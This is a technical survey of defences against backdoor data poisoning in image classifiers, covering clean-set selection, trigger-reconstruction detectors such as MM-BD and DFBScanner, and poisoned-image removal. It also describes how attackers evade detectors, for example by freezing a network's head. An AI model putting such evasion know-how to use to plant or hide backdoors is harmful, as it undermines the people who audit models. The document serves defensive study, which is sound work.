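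On CIFAR-10, Meta-Sift selected 1,000 images, none of them poisoned, under each of 12 attacks. Five earlier automatic methods often did worse than random selection. Two attempts to disguise the poisoned images from Meta-Sift failed. In a test on German traffic signs, the Neural Cleanse repair reduced attack success to 16.4% with images Meta-Sift selected, slightly better than the 18.8% with a trusted set.

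The method can reliably select only about 5% of a collection, which is plenty for detection but too little to train a good classifier. It also assumes that poisoned images are a minority in every class. If there are many classes, an attacker can break that assumption by poisoning a small share of the whole dataset.

Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, retested Meta-Sift as a complete defence. On ImageNet, the resulting networks kept roughly 66% to 80% accuracy, and the attack succeeded at most 1% of the time. On CIFAR-100, accuracy was only 9% to 13%, and attack success rose from 8% at a poisoning rate of 0.5% to 68% at 20%. CIFAR-100 has 500 training images per class, so an attacker who poisons 1% of the training set and gives every doctored image the same label doubles the size of the target class. This may explain why the attack survived, although the retest measured the finished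 networks and not the purity of the images Meta-Sift selected.

*CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense through Entropy-Based Poisoned Dataset Separation* (2025) also separates a clean subset from poisoned data. Defences that require clean images succeeded in 23 cases when given genuinely clean images equal to 5% of the training set. They succeeded in 35 cases with images separated from the whole poisoned set, and in 25 with images separated from a tenth of it. Much of the improvement from 23 to 35 may come from having more images.

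Both methods need a collection of images to sort through. A defender who has only the trained model must first gather one, and may be able to choose a source that the attacker has not tampered with.

### Is this a mild assumption or a strong one?

Xiang and colleagues consider the need for clean images a mild requirement because anyone who uses a classifier may reasonably have some labelled images for checking its accuracy. Abad and colleagues, who reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences, call a clean held-out set a standard assumption. But they consider it unrealistic to require clean images from the training set, since people who download a model from a public repository usually can't get them. They recommend using other images of the same kind, as the class-pair detector does.

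Zeng and colleagues object that developers increasingly have only untrusted data, such as pictures collected from the internet, and that researchers have rarely asked whether a clean set is available. This problem is serious for someone training a model on millions of images from unknown sources, but less so for the buyer of a finished classifier, who needs far fewer images and can take their own photographs. Two public databases may not be independent, however, because both may contain pictures from the same websites.

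The difficulty of collecting clean images also depends on what the classifier recognises. At 25 images per class, a buyer could check a ten-class vehicle classifier with 250 photographs. The face recogniser in the Neural Cleanse tests, which identifies 1,283 people, would require about 32,000 photographs of those people, and the buyer might have no right to collect them.

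## Can the clean images be replaced or left out?

A defender who has no clean images can make substitutes from the network or use a test that needs no images. Both approaches have detected backdoors and identified the target class. But the image-free tests did much worse when other researchers tried them on a wider range of networks. The most accurate recent image-free tests need a collection of reference networks in place of images.

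### Images synthesised from the network

*DeepInspect* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2019) begins with model inversion, which recovers images of a class from the classifier. To replace a photograph of an automobile, the detector adjusts an image's pixels by gradient descent until the network classifies the image as an automobile with high confidence. In their timing tests, the researchers recovered five images per class.

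They then train a generator, a second network that produces a possible trigger for any target class. The detector adds each trigger to a synthetic image and passes the result to the classifier. The training loss rewards triggers that produce the target label and penalises those whose L1 norm exceeds a limit. They tune this loss so that the triggers produce the target label at least 95% of the time. The detector then looks for a class with an unusually small trigger, using a version of Neural Cleanse's median rule that measures spread only among trigger sizes below the median.

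Chen and colleagues tested five backdoored networks, which recognised digits, traffic signs, faces and the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. The anomaly scores were between 3.1 and 7.0 for the backdoored networks and below the alarm level of 2 for their clean counterparts. Five networks are too few to establish an error rate.

They also ran Neural Cleanse, an ordinary trigger search, on the synthetic images. On traffic signs, it missed square triggers 2, 12 and 16 pixels wide, while DeepInspect missed none of the sizes tested. With real clean images, the two methods performed about equally well, so the synthetic images seem to have hurt Neural Cleanse more than DeepInspect.

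The researchers call their method black-box because it needs only the classifier's confidence scores. But training such a generator usually means sending gradients back through the classifier, which requires access to its weights. A defender with only the scores would have to estimate those gradients.

Model inversion may also put part of the trigger into the images it generates, a risk that real photographs from a trusted source don't have. In a poisoned network, the trigger raises the probability of "truck", so a search for an image with a high probability of "truck" may add part of the trigger. As with a contaminated clean set, this would matter more for a repair than for a class-pair search.

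### A few images per class, or only noise

*Practical Detection of Trojan Neural Networks* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) presents one detector that needs at least one clean image per class and another that can work from random noise. Neither uses the size of a class's trigger as the test for a backdoor.

The detector with clean images runs two searches for each possible target class. To test "truck", it first looks for a single patch that makes the network misclassify images of all the other classes but not images of trucks. It then finds a separate patch for each non-truck image that makes the network classify that image as a truck. If "truck" is the target of a backdoor, both searches should find the same shortcut.

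To check this, the detector measures the cosine similarity between the network's internal activations for the two altered versions of each image. Cosine similarity is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. In the paper's example of a backdoored network, the similarities were close to 1 for the target class and spread around 0 for other classes.

With two to five images per class, this detector correctly judged 82 of 85 backdoored networks and 84 of 85 clean ones. Neural Cleanse correctly judged 48 of the backdoored networks and 54 of the clean ones. The detector used a similarity threshold of 0.7, which suited these networks. Across thresholds from about 0.54 to 0.90, its guaranteed detection rate was 76.5%.

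The second detector starts from noise and looks for a patch that strongly activates the neurons just before the network's final layers. A poisoned network tends to have a few neurons that respond very strongly to the trigger, so the search gives each neuron a weight, which lets it concentrate on those few. The detector then measures how much the patch raised each class's score. An unusually large rise for one class suggests that this class is the backdoor's target.

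The detector had an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.99 in a test on ten backdoored and ten clean networks. The AUC is the probability that a random backdoored network scores higher than a random clean one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Without any clean images, the detector recovered patches that often had the shape of the real trigger, although their colour and position could differ.

Both detectors did worse when the backdoor itself was unreliable:

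| Share of training data poisoned | Attack success rate | AUC with clean images | AUC with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 30% | 0.82 | 0.70 |
| 0.7% | 65% | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| 1% | 82% | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| 10% | 99% | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The clean images made a clear difference only for the weakest backdoor. A defender with one network and no reference networks also still has to choose an alarm threshold, and can't get it from an AUC.

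### MM-BD: looking for an unusually wide margin

MM-BD needs no clean images and sets its own threshold by comparing the network's classes with one another. It uses the logits, which are the network's raw class scores. The margin of a class on an input is its logit minus the highest logit of any other class. If the logit for "truck" is 12 and the highest other logit is 5, the truck margin is 7.

For each class $c$, the detector looks for the input with the largest margin:

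$$r_c = \max_{x}\Big[g_c(x)-\max_{k\ne c} g_k(x)\Big]$$

Here $g_c$ is the logit of class $c$, and $x$ can be any array of valid pixel values, whether or not it looks like a photograph. The search starts from random pixels and uses gradient ascent to increase the margin. It may stop at a local maximum, so Wang and colleagues used 30 random starts for each class and kept the largest margin.

A network with $K$ classes gives $K$ margins. MM-BD applies the same kind of Gamma test as the class-pair detector, but sets aside only the largest value, $r_{\max}$:

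$$p = 1-H_0(r_{\max})^{K-1}$$

Here $H_0$ is the distribution fitted to the other margins, and the class with the largest margin is the suspected target. With ten classes and a threshold of 0.05, the detector raises an alarm only if the largest margin is so high that about one clean class in 176 would exceed it. The detector has to estimate that cutoff from nine margins, while the class-pair test uses 81 numbers.

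#### Why a trigger should widen the margin

The researchers attribute the wide margin to overfitting to a repeated pattern. Photographs of trucks differ in model, colour, angle and lighting, so no single feature appears in all of them. The trigger is the same in every doctored image and has to outweigh everything in the picture that indicates an automobile, so training makes the network respond to it very strongly. This response raises the truck logit and lowers the others, both of which widen the margin.

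In one example, a small network sorts points on a plane into three classes, each with 500 training points. Adding 10 poisoned points gave the target class an abnormally large maximum margin, and adding 100 made it stand out more.

They also compared a backdoored image classifier, whose target class was "deer", with a clean one. For each network, they searched for an input that maximized the deer logit, without trying to lower the other logits. The other logits still fell much further in the backdoored network, as the explanation predicts.

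Maximising the logit alone would be a poor test, however. In a clean network trained on TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes, an input that maximised the "plunger" logit also produced a high "drumstick" logit, perhaps because the objects look alike. The margin was therefore small. If many classes overlap with another class in this way, a clean class that doesn't can look like an outlier. Maximising the margin avoids much of this problem, because the search can look for an input that separates plungers from drumsticks.

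#### The linear argument and its gaps

Wang and colleagues support their explanation with a short derivation. Suppose each logit is a weighted sum of the pixel values, $g_c(x)=w_c\cdot x$, and the trained network classifies every training image correctly with a margin of at least $\tau$. Take a clean image $x_s$ from source class $s$. Since the network classifies it correctly,

$$w_s\cdot x_s-w_t\cdot x_s\ \ge\ \tau$$

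The attacker adds the trigger $v$ and labels the result $t$. The network also gets this label right, so

$$w_t\cdot(x_s+v)-w_s\cdot(x_s+v)\ \ge\ \tau$$

Adding the two inequalities cancels the terms with $x_s$ and leaves

$$w_t\cdot v-w_s\cdot v\ \ge\ 2\tau$$

The trigger alone thus puts the target class at least $2\tau$ ahead of the source class. It needs one $\tau$ to cancel the source class's lead and another to give the target class a lead.

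The algebra is right, but it falls short of the conclusion that the target class will stand out. The bound compares the target only with source classes, whereas the detector's margin compares it with every class. In this invented example, $\tau$ is 2 and only automobiles are a source:

| Input | Automobile logit | Truck logit | Frog logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean automobile | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| Trigger alone | 0 | 4 | 4.5 |
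| Automobile with trigger | 5 | 7 | 4.5 |

The network classifies the first and third inputs correctly with a margin of 2. On the trigger alone, "truck" leads "automobile" by 4, which is $2\tau$, but "frog" has the highest logit. The derivation therefore does not guarantee any margin for "truck" over all the other classes. This gap in the derivation disappears if every class other than the target is a source.

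The other gap is that the derivation gives a minimum for the target class's margin but no maximum for the clean classes' margins. In the same linear model, doubling an image's pixel values doubles its margin. If a clean class has one training image with no pixel value above 0.5, the doubled image is still valid and has a margin of at least $2\tau$, so that class has the same guaranteed minimum as the target.

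The derivation also assumes an additive trigger and treats the trigger by itself as an input. A trigger that darkens some pixels isn't a valid image, because it has negative values. The case for MM-BD therefore depends on experiments with real networks.

### The main benchmark

Wang and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet and GTSRB, a dataset of German traffic signs. They used five triggers: a faint chessboard, a single altered pixel, a patch of random noise, a patch of one colour and a blended patch. On CIFAR-10, they tested each trigger with one source class and with all nine, and trained 30 networks for each combination.

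The six rival detectors are Neural Cleanse, TABOR, MNTD, the class-pair detector, the 2020 detector that compares two kinds of patch, and ABS, which stimulates individual neurons to find any that can change the predicted class. The researchers used the best threshold they could find for some rivals, but kept MM-BD's threshold at 0.05 throughout.

The table gives the percentage of CIFAR-10 networks that each detector classified correctly, averaged over the triggers in each group. For a backdoored network, the detector also had to identify the right target class.

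| Detector | Clean images per class | Clean networks | Additive, 1 source | Additive, 9 sources | Patch or blended, 1 source | Patch or blended, 9 sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 10 | 57 | 62 | 68 | 73 | 69 |
| TABOR | 10 | 70 | 72 | 93 | 54 | 76 |
| ABS | 1 | 93 | 47 | 73 | 67 | 78 |
| MNTD | thousands | 73 | 43 | 33 | 63 | 67 |
| Patch comparison (2020) | 5 | 50 | 28 | 55 | 22 | 31 |
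| Class-pair detector | 100 | 77 | 97 | 98 | 29 | 33 |
| MM-BD | 0 | 87 | 85 | 95 | 84 | 100 |

The class-pair detector was best on the additive triggers it was designed for and missed most of the others. MM-BD did well on both types, because it makes no assumption about how the attacker embeds the trigger. Combining the class-pair detector with ABS, so that a network was flagged if either detector flagged it, caught 86% of the attacks, compared with 91% for MM-BD. The combination also falsely flagged a third of the clean networks.

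MM-BD detected 147 of the 150 networks with nine source classes but only 127 of the 150 with one. One would expect this drop from the gap in the linear argument, although the experiment doesn't establish that as the cause.

The method raised four false alarms on 30 clean CIFAR-10 networks, more than the one or two expected at a threshold of 0.05. The researchers suspect that nine margins are too few for a good fit. Lowering the threshold to 0.005 removed the false alarms but reduced the detection rate from 91% to 82%.

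On datasets with more classes, MM-BD falsely flagged none of 30 clean CIFAR-100 networks, none of 10 clean TinyImageNet networks, and three of 30 clean traffic-sign networks. All the attacks on these datasets had many source classes, and MM-BD detected between 87% and 100% of them for every trigger except the chessboard. It detected only 73% of the chessboard attacks on traffic signs. A version of the class-pair detector that searched once per target class detected all of those attacks, using two clean images per class.

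MM-BD was also the fastest method in the timing tests. It took 27 seconds per CIFAR-10 network, compared with 308 for Neural Cleanse and 343 for the class-pair detector. On TinyImageNet, it took about eight minutes, while Neural Cleanse took three hours.

### What a defender gives up without clean images

MM-BD produces one number per class, so it can identify "truck" as the target class but can't show whether the trigger works on automobiles, frogs or every other class. To find the source classes, a defender has to perturb images of each class and check which ones the classifier then labels as trucks.

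It also does not estimate the trigger. The input with the widest truck margin may contain something like the trigger, but it can also contain wheels, headlights and anything else that favours "truck", and the search does not separate these. The class-pair search partly avoids this problem because it starts with real automobile images and keeps the change to them small.

A defender who can't estimate the trigger can't use it to retrain the network. Wang and colleagues propose a different repair, MM-BM, which limits how strongly each neuron can respond. The idea is that a trigger works through unusually large activations, so a low enough limit should block it without affecting how the network classifies ordinary images. The method leaves the network's weights unchanged, but it needs clean images to find how low the limits can go before accuracy on ordinary images drops.

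With 20 clean images per class on CIFAR-10, MM-BM reduced the average attack success rate to between 2% and 12% for four of the five triggers. Accuracy on ordinary images fell by up to about four percentage points. The fifth trigger, the chessboard, still succeeded more than 99% of the time, because it raises the activations of many neurons slightly rather than those of a few neurons greatly. Even with 500 images per class, it succeeded more than 50% of the time.

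Synthetic images may be able to replace clean ones. Chen and colleagues retrained their five backdoored networks on images from model inversion. They added generated triggers to some of the images but kept the correct labels. The attack success rate fell from at least 97% to between 7% and 10%, and accuracy changed by at most one percentage point. Real clean images would have reduced attack success further, to about 3%. This repair depends on DeepInspect's trigger generator, which MM-BD doesn't have.

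Clean images can also make the detection itself more accurate: Yang and colleagues later improved MM-BD by giving it ten per class.

### Detectors from 2025 and 2026

Two recent detectors from one research group examine only the last part of the network, called the head. The earlier layers turn an image into a list of numbers, called features, and the head turns these features into class scores. Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing*, present HTell, which feeds random features straight into the head.

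HTell is based on the expectation that poisoning enlarges the region of feature space that the head assigns to the target class, so more of the random inputs should land in or near it. HTell averages the probability that the head gives each class across these inputs and raises an alarm if the highest average exceeds a threshold. The test uses no search or gradients, so it takes about 13 milliseconds. On 4,850 backdoored networks and 426 clean ones, it detected 99.0% of the backdoors and falsely flagged 2.1% of the clean networks.

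DFBScanner, which Yu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection*, describe, doesn't run the network at all. It reads the weights of the final layer. During training, the gradient of the loss with respect to the target's weights $w_t$ on a triggered image is

$$(p_t-1)\,f(\tilde{x})$$

where $p_t$ is the probability of the target class and $f(\tilde{x})$ are the image's features. While $p_t$ is small, each doctored image therefore pushes $w_t$ strongly towards the features of triggered images. Depending on the network and the trigger, this may show up in the average weight, the spread of the weights or the constant added to the class's score. DFBScanner combines up to 62 such measurements into a profile of the classes and compares it with the average profile of clean networks. It detected 97.2% of 4,320 backdoored networks and flagged 4.2% of 382 clean ones,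 in about a millisecond each.

#### Reference networks instead of images

Neither method needs images to inspect a network, but both must first be calibrated on other networks. The researchers trained 85 clean and 485 backdoored networks to calibrate HTell, and 160 clean and 864 backdoored networks to calibrate DFBScanner. These networks used the same datasets and architectures as the test networks, and training them took far more images than any trigger search uses. A buyer who can't find 25 photographs per class probably can't train a clean classifier for the same task.

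*CSO-LLM* (2026) similarly objects that some earlier work on language models needs a set of clean models to set the detection threshold. MM-BD avoids this requirement by using the network's other classes for comparison.

The researchers tested DFBScanner without reference networks, for the case where someone downloads a whole collection. They mixed three backdoored networks of each type into a larger group of clean ones and looked for outliers. DFBScanner found 51 of 54 backdoored networks and raised no false alarms on 382 clean ones. This approach could suit a model-sharing site that holds many networks for the same task, but it doesn't help someone who buys a single classifier.

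#### Older data-free detectors on new networks

The HTell paper also retested earlier data-free methods on 1,350 backdoored and 232 clean networks. MM-BD detected only 35% of the backdoors and flagged 19% of the clean networks, even after the researchers tuned its threshold for each combination of dataset and architecture. BARBIE, a data-free detector from 2025, detected 88% of the backdoors but also flagged 59% of the clean networks. The 2020 detector that starts from noise detected fewer than 10% of the backdoors.

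Many of these attacks used triggers that vary from image to image or distort the whole picture, which are harder to detect than those in MM-BD's main benchmark. But this can't be the whole explanation, because MM-BD also caught few attacks in a separate test with ordinary patches on CIFAR-10: 25% on ResNet-18 networks and 6% on GoogleNet networks. In its own benchmark, it had caught at least 77% of patch attacks on ResNet-18. The two groups trained their networks differently, which may have affected the size of the margins.

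The retests come from the inventors of a competing method, and their results also vary between papers. The detector that starts from noise scored 7% in the HTell paper and 22% in the DFBScanner paper, on overlapping sets of networks. MM-BD still did poorly in both, at 35% and 39%.

An attacker who controls training can also evade the new detectors. Yu and colleagues trained a clean network, froze its head and trained the backdoor into the earlier layers. HTell's detection rate fell to 11% on CIFAR-10 and 5% on traffic signs, while ordinary accuracy dropped by less than one percentage point. Feeding the random inputs in one block earlier raised the detection rate to 92% and 89%, but the attacker had not prepared for that change.

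## Why can the detector not say which training images are poisoned?

The class-pair detector gives a verdict, a pair of classes and an estimate of the trigger. In the running example, it could report a backdoor from "automobile" to "truck", but it could not pick out the 1,000 doctored automobile images from the 6,000 training images labelled "truck". Whoever trained the network would want to identify those images, to retrain without them or find out who supplied them.

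One reason is that Xiang and colleagues designed the detector for people who never see the training set. A buyer could get around this by sending the detector's result to the seller, who has the images. The seller could then subtract the estimated trigger from every image labelled "truck" and run the images through the network again. The network should now classify a doctored automobile as an automobile but still classify a real truck as a truck.

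In practice, the detector often fails to identify the poisoned images, even with the full training set. The search looks for a pattern that is enough to cause the misclassification when added to an image. Finding the poisoned images requires a pattern whose removal undoes the misclassification, and the two patterns can be very different.

### Enough to cause the error, too little to undo it

Suppose an image consists of two numbers, $a$ and $b$, and the network assigns it to class $t$ if $3a + 3b$ exceeds 2. Clean images of the source class have $a = b = 0$. The attacker's trigger is $(1, 1)$, so for an image with the trigger, $3a + 3b$ is 6 and the network assigns it to $t$.

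The search starts at zero and raises both numbers equally, because they have the same effect on the score. It stops as soon as the score passes 2, at about $(1/3, 1/3)$, which is enough to move a clean image into class $t$. But subtracting this pattern from an image with the trigger leaves $(2/3, 2/3)$, which scores about 4, so the network still assigns the image to $t$.

More generally, if the trigger adds $T$ to the score and the threshold is $h$, the search finds a pattern that adds about $h$. Subtracting that pattern leaves about $T - h$, which is below the threshold only if $T < 2h$. In this simple model, removal works only if the trigger is less than twice as strong as it needs to be. Attackers have a reason to make it stronger than that, since they want it to work on difficult images too.

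In the earlier test with an overly strong chessboard, the trigger had a norm of 1.2, while the estimate had a norm of only about 0.10. Even if the estimate had the right shape, subtracting it would leave a chessboard with a norm of about 1.1, which is 11 times the norm that was enough to cause misclassification. The estimate would therefore be almost useless for finding the doctored images, even though it exposed the backdoor.

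The estimate can also have the wrong shape. For example, a network might respond to a chessboard pattern in any quarter of the image. Adding the pattern to one quarter would cause the error, but undoing the error would require clearing all four. Similarly, in one of the networks with a four-pixel trigger, the estimated pattern was concentrated around just one of the four pixels.

### Subtracting the estimate from real training images

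Xiang and colleagues tested the subtraction idea in their 2020 paper on reverse engineering. They poisoned CIFAR-10 with six triggers, one at a time, using 500 doctored images from a single source class. For each trigger, they trained a network, ran the original search on the true pair of classes, and subtracted the resulting pattern from the training images labelled with the target class. They flagged an image if the network then gave it a different label.

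| Trigger | Doctored images found | Clean target-class images wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Faint chessboard over the whole image | 0% | 3.2% |
| Faint grid of dots over the whole image | 63.0% | 0.7% |
| Small cross | 3.8% | 0.7% |
| Small square | 43.8% | 0.1% |
| Four pixels | 58.4% | 0.4% |
| Small L-shape | 96.0% | 0.8% |

For the chessboard pattern, whose target class was "truck", the test flagged about 160 of the 5,000 real trucks and none of the 500 doctored automobiles. The search had reconstructed only a patch of the chessboard. For the L, it had recovered both the shape and the position, which explains why subtraction worked so well there.

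The researchers gave the method the true pair of classes, which a real defender would have to infer, so wrong guesses about the classes can't explain the failures. They used only one network per trigger, so the exact percentages would probably change if the experiment were repeated. But a method that finds anywhere from none to nearly all of the doctored images is of little use to a defender, who can't tell which case applies.

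### Searching for a pattern that can be removed

The same paper changes what the search optimises. For each pair of classes, the new search maximises

$$\frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}_t|}\sum_{x\in\mathcal{D}_t}\log\big(1-p(t\mid[x-v]_c)\big)\;+\;\frac{\lambda}{|\mathcal{D}_s|}\sum_{x\in\mathcal{D}_s}\log p(t\mid[x+v]_c)$$

Here $\mathcal{D}_s$ and $\mathcal{D}_t$ are the training images labelled $s$ and $t$. The second term serves the same purpose as the original search. The first term rewards a pattern that, when subtracted from images labelled "truck", stops the network from classifying them as trucks. A small pattern can do this for the doctored automobiles, because they all contain the same trigger, but not for many real trucks, which have no single removable feature in common.

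The weight $\lambda$ balances the two terms and is normally 1. As $\lambda$ grows, the first term matters less, and the search approaches the original one.

In the example with four quarters, extending the pattern beyond the first quarter does little for the original search, because the classifier already labels the automobiles as trucks. The new term keeps improving as the pattern spreads to the other three quarters, because subtracting the pattern removes the whole trigger from the poisoned images only when the pattern covers all four.

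The search still stops once it has moved a target fraction of the source-class images, here 0.95, so the change helps with the pattern's shape more than with its strength. In the example with two numbers, the altered search would still stop at about $(1/3, 1/3)$, and subtraction would still fail. This may be why the method did worse as the researchers strengthened a chessboard trigger. It found about 96% of the doctored images when the trigger changed pixels by one step on the 0 to 255 scale and 97% at three steps, but 89% at five and 71% at nine. The researchers designed the method for invisible triggers, and a nine-step chessboard is visible.

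After the search, the detector applies the statistical test that fits a null distribution separately for each target class. If the test detects a backdoor, the defender subtracts the winning pattern from every image with the target label, removes the images whose predicted class changes, and trains a new network on the rest. The table gives the results for the same six attacks.

| Trigger | Doctored images found | Clean target-class images removed | Attack success after retraining |
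|---|---|---|---|
| Chessboard | 94.8% | 8.4% | 4.9% |
| Grid of dots | 97.2% | 0.3% | 2.7% |
| Cross | 95.6% | 8.6% | 2.2% |
| Square | 92.8% | 2.8% | 1.1% |
| Four pixels | 83.0% | 0.2% | 3.5% |
| L-shape | 98.6% | 10.8% | 0.8% |

The full experiment covered 18 attacks, since each trigger also had a version with three source classes and one with nine. The researchers ran all 18 on a wide 18-layer ResNet and on a compact one with fewer filters. The method detected every attack on both networks and identified the correct target class each time. It falsely flagged one of 12 clean networks. It found between 83% and 100% of the poisoned images and removed between 0% and 21% of the clean images in the target class. After retraining, no attack succeeded more than 4.9% of the time, and accuracy on ordinary images stayed about the same.

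Retraining worked even when the search missed some doctored images. In the four-pixel attack, 85 of the 500 remained in the training set, but that was too few to plant a reliable backdoor.

The list of removed images is much weaker as evidence against a data supplier. In the chessboard attack in the table, the method removed about 474 doctored automobiles and 420 real trucks, so nearly half of the removed images were clean. For the same attack on the compact network, it removed 468 doctored images and about 1,045 real trucks.

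Retraining from scratch has an advantage over teaching the old network to ignore the estimated trigger. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (Abad, Franch and colleagues, 2026) found that other patterns can activate the same backdoor even after a repair has neutralised the original trigger.

Results on other datasets were similar, although the paper reports only one attack on each. On handwritten digits, pictures of clothing, German traffic signs and CIFAR-100, the method found 93.5% to 99.7% of the poisoned images and wrongly removed 1.4% to 5.8% of the clean images in the target class. On CIFAR-10 with the wide network, the method took about 46 minutes, nearly as long as training the network.

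### Why this version needs no clean set

In the altered method, the defender trains a network on the suspect data and then searches for triggers using the same data, without any trusted images.

This works because the doctored automobiles are labelled "truck", so they don't contaminate the images labelled "automobile". The altered search uses their presence among the images labelled "truck".

The detector thus needs separate clean images mainly when the training set is unavailable. A developer who has the training set can use its images of each possible source class instead, even without knowing whether an attack took place. The 36 detections and single false alarm show that this can work, at least for faint triggers on small images.

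The developer also has to control training. The researchers trained the network used for the search without their usual random cropping and flipping, so that it would learn the trigger itself and not shifted or resized copies.

The method also depends on the attacker using wrong labels. In a clean-label attack, the attacker adds the trigger to images of real trucks and keeps the label "truck". The images labelled "automobile" would still be clean, so the search might well find the trigger. But subtracting the trigger from a poisoned image leaves an ordinary truck, which the network should still classify as a truck. The removal test would then detect no change of class.

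### Looking for the poison in the network's activations

Earlier methods look for the doctored images without estimating the trigger. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, found that these images leave a trace in the activations of a network trained on them. Their method goes through the classes one at a time:

1. Run every training image with the class's label through the network, and record its activations $h_i$ at a late layer.
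2. Subtract the class average $\bar{h}$ from each.
3. Find the direction $u$ in which the results vary most.
4. Give each image the score $\big((h_i-\bar{h})\cdot u\big)^2$, which is large if the image lies far from the average in that direction.
5. Remove the images with the highest scores, and retrain the network from scratch after treating every class this way.

The defender has to supply an upper limit on the number of poisoned images, and the method removes 1.5 times that number from every class. It does this whether or not there is an attack, so the removals don't show whether the data was poisoned.

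Tran and colleagues prove that such a score can separate the two groups if their average activations are far enough apart. Let $\varepsilon$ be the share of doctored images in the class, $\Delta$ the difference between the two averages, and $\sigma^2$ an upper limit on the variance within either group in any direction. The condition is

$$\|\Delta\|^2 \ge \frac{6\sigma^2}{\varepsilon}$$

If the condition holds, there is a cut-off that puts less than a share $\varepsilon$ of each group on the wrong side. This is because the gap between the groups adds variance of $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\|\Delta\|^2$ along the line joining the two averages, which under this condition is at least $6(1-\varepsilon)\sigma^2$. The variance at right angles to that line is at most $\sigma^2$, so the direction of greatest variance points largely from one group to the other.

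Poisoned images are harder to find when they are rare. If 9% of the images in a class are poisoned, the condition requires a gap of about eight standard deviations, and at 1% more than 24. These are worst-case guarantees, so the method may also work with smaller gaps.

In tests on CIFAR-10, Tran and colleagues planted a backdoor with only 250 doctored images, 5% of a class. Their method often removed all the doctored images, and retraining brought the misclassification rate to within one percentage point of a clean network's. The same analysis didn't work on raw pixels, so training the network seems to separate the doctored images from the clean ones.

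Activation clustering, another method from 2018, starts from similar activations. As Xiang and colleagues describe it, it reduces each image's activations to about ten numbers and divides the images of each class into two clusters. If a class's two clusters are well separated, the method reports an attack and removes the smaller cluster.

They compared both methods with their own on the 18 attacks. Each cell of the table gives the share of doctored images found, then the share of clean target-class images wrongly removed, both averaged over the attacks.

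| Method | Wide network | Compact network |
|---|---|---|
| Altered search and subtraction | 96%, 4% | 96%, 8% |
| Activation clustering | 91%, 5% | 72%, 31% |
| Spectral signatures | 89%, 10% | 47%, 15% |

The comparison gave the two older methods an advantage by supplying the fact that there was an attack and the class it targeted. Spectral signatures was also set to remove 1,000 images, about twice the number of poisoned ones, which explains most of its false removals on the wide network.

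Both methods did much worse on the compact network, where the activations of doctored and clean images overlapped. On that network, the chessboard attacks still succeeded at least 94.8% of the time after cleansing with spectral signatures. Activation clustering also removed clean images, 45% of them in the worst case. If the doctored images don't form a group of their own, the two clusters may reflect two natural kinds of truck, and the method then throws out one kind.

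The alarm threshold for activation clustering is also hard to set. On clean CIFAR-10 data, the highest separation score was 0.52 for the wide network but only 0.23 to 0.29 for three other network types. A threshold high enough to avoid false alarms on the wide network missed more than half of the attacks.

Researchers still use spectral signatures as part of larger systems. *SCRUB-FL* (2026) applies them to federated learning, in which many participants train one model together without sharing their data. Each participant uses the scores to pick out a suspicious subset of their own data before the main defence begins.

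### A trigger can look like any other feature

All of these methods make assumptions about the attack. Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* that without some assumption about the data or the attack, nothing distinguishes a trigger from a natural feature.

In one of their examples, they pasted computer-generated hats onto ImageNet pictures of cats and left the labels correct. Adding a hat to other pictures then pushed the network towards "cat". Each doctored picture showed a correctly labelled cat in a hat, which could easily occur in an unpoisoned dataset.

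Some features act as triggers without any attack. Adding a small tennis ball to a photograph can make an ordinary ImageNet classifier label it "tennis ball", and antlers have a similar effect for "deer" in CIFAR-10. If a detector flagged the training images behind these effects for removal, it would remove ordinary pictures of tennis balls and deer.

This argument leaves detection possible, but it means each method can fail when its assumption is wrong. Spectral signatures and activation clustering assume that doctored images have distinctive activations, and the altered search assumes a faint trigger and wrong labels. An attacker who knows a method's assumption can try to violate it.

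Khaddaj and colleagues propose a different assumption, that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training set. To define strength, let $g(k)$ be the network's average performance on images with a feature when the training set contains $k$ other images with that feature. The strength is

$$s(k)=g(k+1)-g(k)$$

which is the improvement from one more such image. A few pictures of a rare dog breed improve recognition of that breed quickly, so the breed is a strong feature. Another picture with grass in it makes little difference. The researchers defend the assumption by pointing out that if a natural feature were stronger than the trigger, it would make a better trigger, and a defence would have no reason to flag the attacker's one first.

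To measure strength, they trained 100,000 small networks for each attack, usually on random halves of CIFAR-10. They used the results to estimate how much each training image affects the prediction for every other image. A group of images that strongly support one another is likely to share a strong feature, so they searched for such groups and removed the 10% of images that appeared in them most often.

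They tested this on eight attacks, four with wrong labels and four with correct ones. After retraining, the networks correctly classified 83% to 85% of images with the trigger, compared with 11% to 83% for activation clustering and 13% to 86% for spectral signatures. The method lowered accuracy on ordinary images by 1.6 to 3.3 percentage points. Another method, inverse self-paced learning, did about as well or slightly better on six of the attacks with far less training, but was weaker on the other two.

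In one of the eight attacks, the strength estimate nearly failed at first. With 5% of the training set poisoned, even a random half of the set contained so many doctored images that adding one more made no difference, so the trigger's measured strength was close to zero. Training on random subsets of 30% solved the problem. The researchers discovered the problem because they knew which images were doctored, which a real defender would not know. The chessboard pattern poses a similar difficulty, because removing one part of it changes little when the rest is enough.

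### Starting from an attack that has already happened

A defender who has caught an attacker using the backdoor has a real image with the real trigger, which the class-pair detector lacks. *Poison Forensics* (Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2022) uses such an image to trace the attack back to the training data.

The method needs the misclassified image, the label it received, the network and the whole training set. It groups the training images by their effect on the network's weights, then uses a fast approximation of retraining to check whether the network would make the same mistake without a given group. If it would, the method rules that group out. It repeats this with the remaining images until only those responsible for the mistake are left.

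Working with groups of images matters because a single poisoned image has little effect. Influence functions, a standard way to estimate how much each training image contributed to a prediction, reached less than 69% precision and recall on a simple CIFAR-10 attack. On ImageNet, the calculation hadn't finished after 15 days on four GPUs.

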